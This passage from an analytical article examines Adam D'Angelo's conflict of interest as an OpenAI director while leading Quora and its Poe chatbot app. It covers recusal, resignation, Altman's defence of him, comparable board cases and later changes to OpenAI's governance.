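Whatever D'Angelo's reasons for voting against Altman, OpenAI had to manage his conflict for as long as he held both positions. The usual remedies are for the director to disclose the conflict, stay out of discussions and votes it affects, or resign from one of the positions. Douglas Chia, a governance specialist at Rutgers Law School, told Meyer that directors normally disclose the conflict first, and the board then decides what else to do. Usually it lets the director keep both positions and leave the room when the conflict "really comes into play".

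Disclosure lets the other directors discount what a conflicted colleague tells them. If D'Angelo argued for cheaper access to GPT-4, a director who knew about Poe could ask for a second opinion. But D'Angelo could still vote and see OpenAI's confidential plans.

Recusal keeps a director from voting on a matter, but only if the board can separate that matter from the rest of its business. Suppose, hypothetically, that OpenAI's directors discussed the GPT Store and next year's budget at the same meeting in September 2023. D'Angelo could have left for the first item, but if the budget had a line for payments to bot builders, he would have learned from it that a store was coming and roughly what OpenAI meant to pay. Chia himself mentioned the objection that a director who leaves the room may still know too much about both companies.

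A director who resigns stops voting and receiving new information, but he keeps what he has already learned, and the board loses his expertise. A chief executive can also use a conflict as a pretext for removing a director who asks awkward questions. Toner suspected this when Altman suggested in April 2023 that D'Angelo should step down.

### Altman's statement

On 29 November 2023 (30 November UTC), the day OpenAI confirmed its new board, Altman (2023) defended D'Angelo on X. Altman was chief executive again but not yet a director, so D'Angelo was one of the three people who could dismiss him.

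Altman wrote that D'Angelo had always been "very clear" with him and the board about the potential conflict. The directors knew of it by April 2023, when Altman emailed them to complain about Poe. It isn't clear whether D'Angelo had told them in August 2022, when Quora started building the app, or later.

He also wrote that D'Angelo had recused himself "when appropriate", but gave no examples and did not say who decided when recusal was appropriate. There is no public record of D'Angelo recusing himself from a specific OpenAI decision because of Quora, whether on model prices, GPTs or the store.

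D'Angelo did stay out of overseeing the independent review of Altman's firing, but probably because the lawyers would be examining his own decision, not because of Poe. In *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, Altman told staff that D'Angelo would help oversee the review. An update on 8 December put only the new chair, Bret Taylor, and the economist Larry Summers on the committee in charge.

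Altman is the only source for the claim that D'Angelo had offered to leave if the board ever thought it necessary. The claim is at least compatible with the April 2023 email, since Altman was then asking the board to agree that D'Angelo should go. Toner objected to this.

Altman's statement that Quora was a large customer is better supported. D'Angelo had said publicly that Quora paid for OpenAI's models, though neither company has published the amount. Altman added that OpenAI had found it helpful to have a customer on the board. Brockman disagreed, as his complaint in April showed.

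Altman expected more such conflicts as OpenAI grew. He said the company would handle them with "full disclosure" and let the board decide each case.

### Should he have voted on Altman's job?

A director who sits out every product decision still has to decide whether to vote on the chief executive, since that vote can affect all of those decisions.

The argument for abstaining is that Altman led OpenAI's product strategy. If D'Angelo could not properly vote against the store, he should not have been able to achieve the same result by voting to remove Altman. Nell Minow, vice chair of the advisory firm ValueEdge Advisors, told Meyer that recusal from particular votes was unlikely to resolve conflicts over AI, because AI affects "every aspect of operations and strategy". She was discussing directors of Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, but her point applies even more to a company whose whole business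 is AI. The board also needed OpenAI's staff and investors to believe its reasons, and D'Angelo's participation gave them grounds for doubt.

The argument for letting a director with a conflict vote is that choosing and dismissing the chief executive is a board's most important job, and a director who can't take part in it is of little use. A strict recusal rule would also help chief executives disqualify their critics. Under such a rule, Altman could have stopped D'Angelo from voting on his future by launching a competitor to Poe.

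Abstaining would not have been neutral either, because if D'Angelo had abstained, Altman would probably have kept his job. Altman also had a much more direct interest in the result than D'Angelo did. A rule that counted only the votes of directors without a personal stake would have avoided the problem. It would have excluded both men, and the other four directors would have voted three to one for removal, assuming that Brockman backed Altman.

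If the board fired Altman because it could not trust what he told it, D'Angelo was on balance entitled to vote, because Quora had no commercial interest in that question. He would not have been entitled to vote if the directors had fired Altman for releasing products too quickly, because Poe could have gained from a slower OpenAI. In either case, D'Angelo should have told the other three how the decision might affect Quora and let them decide whether he should take part. Whether he did so is not public.

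### Choosing one seat or keeping both

Minow and Charles Elson, the Delaware governance expert, would have dealt with the problem before any such vote. Minow thought that directors with competing interests should decide which company came first and give up the other seat to someone "independent and objective". Elson said the case for leaving grows stronger as the companies compete more. By that standard, D'Angelo's position was tolerable in 2018, doubtful once Poe opened to user-made bots in April 2023, and very hard to defend after DevDay.

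David Berger, a partner at the Silicon Valley law firm Wilson Sonsini, was more forgiving. He told Meyer that companies often recruit directors because they know the industry, and must then judge whether to trust them not to misuse what they learn. He linked this attitude to California's strong laws against noncompete agreements, which reflect a belief that everyone gains when knowledge moves between companies. He also acknowledged that such close ties can encourage monopolies and bubbles.

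D'Angelo fits Berger's argument fairly well. He knew the AI laboratories as a buyer, and by Toner's account he had become one of the directors who watched Altman most closely. But the argument depends on the director's character, which outsiders can't easily judge. Chia noted that even at listed companies, shareholders very rarely vote a conflicted director out. OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders, so it was up to his fellow directors to remove him.

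Reid Hoffman handled similar conflicts differently on two boards. He gave up his OpenAI seat in March 2023, and in his announcement he mentioned Inflection AI, a startup he had co-founded that trained its own models and offered a chatbot called Pi. Yet he stayed on Microsoft's board, where he ran much the same risk of a conflict because Pi competed with Microsoft's Copilot assistants.

Eric Schmidt's case is closer to D'Angelo's. He was Google's chief executive and a director of Apple when the two companies began to compete in smartphones, and he resigned from Apple's board in 2009. However, Poe was a much smaller threat to ChatGPT than Android was to the iPhone, and Poe depended on OpenAI's models.

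In February 2024, three months after becoming OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor launched Sierra, a startup that builds customer-service chatbots for businesses, and he kept both positions. He promised to recuse himself "whenever there is a potential for overlap" (Robison, 2024, *OpenAI Chair Bret Taylor says he’ll recuse himself*). Taylor said that Sierra was a customer of OpenAI and of several other model companies, that he did not see it as a direct competitor, and that his role at OpenAI was governance, not daily operations. Much of this defence would apply equally well to D'Angelo.

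For a few weeks, two of OpenAI's three directors therefore ran companies that bought its models. If the board had discussed prices for outside developers and both men had recused themselves, Summers would have had to decide alone. Altman and three other directors joined in March, which made recusal more practical.

### Why D'Angelo stayed, and the new conflict policy

D'Angelo kept his seat under the deal that brought Altman back. OpenAI did not explain why, but it was most likely a compromise. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, Altman and Brockman did not return to it at first, and Taylor and Summers joined from outside. D'Angelo was the only one of the three directors who had served on the old board and knew its history, and removing him too would have looked like a complete victory for Altman.

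In March 2024 OpenAI announced, in one line of a list of changes, that it was strengthening its conflict-of-interest policy. The list also included new governance guidelines, a whistleblower hotline and more board committees. Taylor said "we have unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders, so D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman, had presumably come to support him.

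Tong and Tiwary (2024) reported for Reuters that the board gave few details of the governance changes, and noted that Altman had invested in many other companies. Those investments were probably at least as important a reason for a new policy as Poe was. OpenAI had already abandoned a commitment to openness, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI quietly scrapped a promise to disclose key documents to the public*. The article says that access to the conflict policy could have shown how much power the new board had over Altman's outside business. It could also have shown whether a director may run a competing product, and who decides when he must recuse himself.

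In May 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman that it was investigating whether investments by nonprofits inflate the value of companies in which their executives or directors hold a stake. Its concerns "center on audit and conflict of interest procedures", but they relate to investments rather than competing products.

OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has been more specific about another board member's outside role. When it announced in September 2026 that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano was joining its board, he was also a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The announcement said that in his government job he would recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Nothing comparable is public about D'Angelo and Quora.

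### A larger role at OpenAI

D'Angelo has gained responsibilities since 2023. In May 2024 he became one of four directors on a new Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI set up to advise the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Fortune (2024) reported that in September OpenAI gave the committee authority to delay launches until its safety concerns were addressed. Altman left the committee, the computer scientist Zico Kolter became its chair, and D'Angelo remained a member.

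The committee's power to delay launches is directly relevant to his conflict of interest. If the committee delayed a model that OpenAI planned to sell to developers, Poe would also have to wait. But delaying a feature available only in ChatGPT could help Poe keep subscribers.

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganized its business as OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation that the foundation controls. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists D'Angelo among the foundation's "independent directors" and lists every foundation director except Kolter as a member of the company's board. D'Angelo therefore helps govern both the company that sells ChatGPT and the nonprofit that controls it.

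Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) confirms that D'Angelo is the only one of the four directors who fired Altman still on the board. *Our structure* names eight foundation directors, the OpenAI Foundation added two business executives in July 2026, and Christiano joined after them. If nobody has left, D'Angelo has one vote in eleven on the foundation's board, compared with one in six in 2023. The board could now excuse him from a decision without much risk of deadlock.

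### Poe's cuts and D'Angelo's move at Quora

Poe's prospects have worsened since Quora's $75 million funding round in January 2024. In April 2026 D'Angelo announced layoffs in the Poe teams and in shared departments. According to LAFFAZ's *Quora Cuts Staff Across Teams*, he said the question-and-answer site was profitable and had been subsidizing Poe, which would now have to "stand on its own financially". He did not say how many people lost their jobs.

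A smaller Poe competes less with ChatGPT, so the conflict matters less to OpenAI than it did. But Quora's profits no longer protect Poe from a rise in model prices, so Quora's leaders have more reason to care what OpenAI charges.

In November 2026 D'Angelo stepped down as Quora's chief executive and became executive chair of its board. John Peacock succeeded him. If Peacock now makes the daily decisions about Poe, D'Angelo has fewer chances to use, even unintentionally, something he heard at an OpenAI meeting. But as head of the board that supervises Peacock, he still owes Quora his loyalty. He also co-founded the company and put $20 million into it in 2012, so he probably still has a large financial stake in it.

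The move does not settle the antitrust question either. The Clayton Act's ban covers directors as well as officers, so it treats an executive chair the same as a chief executive. In 2023, D'Angelo was probably outside the ban because OpenAI's nonprofit had small assets. That no longer protects him, because he is also a director of OpenAI Group, which was worth about $500 billion at the reorganization. Whether the ban now applies depends mainly on Quora's size and how much of its revenue comes from Poe. Quora is a private company and does not publish those figures.

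OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 to sell shares to the public. If it goes public, the disclosure rules for listed companies might require it to report how much Quora pays for OpenAI's models, but perhaps not which votes D'Angelo sat out. Meyer found that when Meta reported in 2023 that it had bought a company partly owned by its director Marc Andreessen's investment firm, it did not specify whether Andreessen had recused himself.
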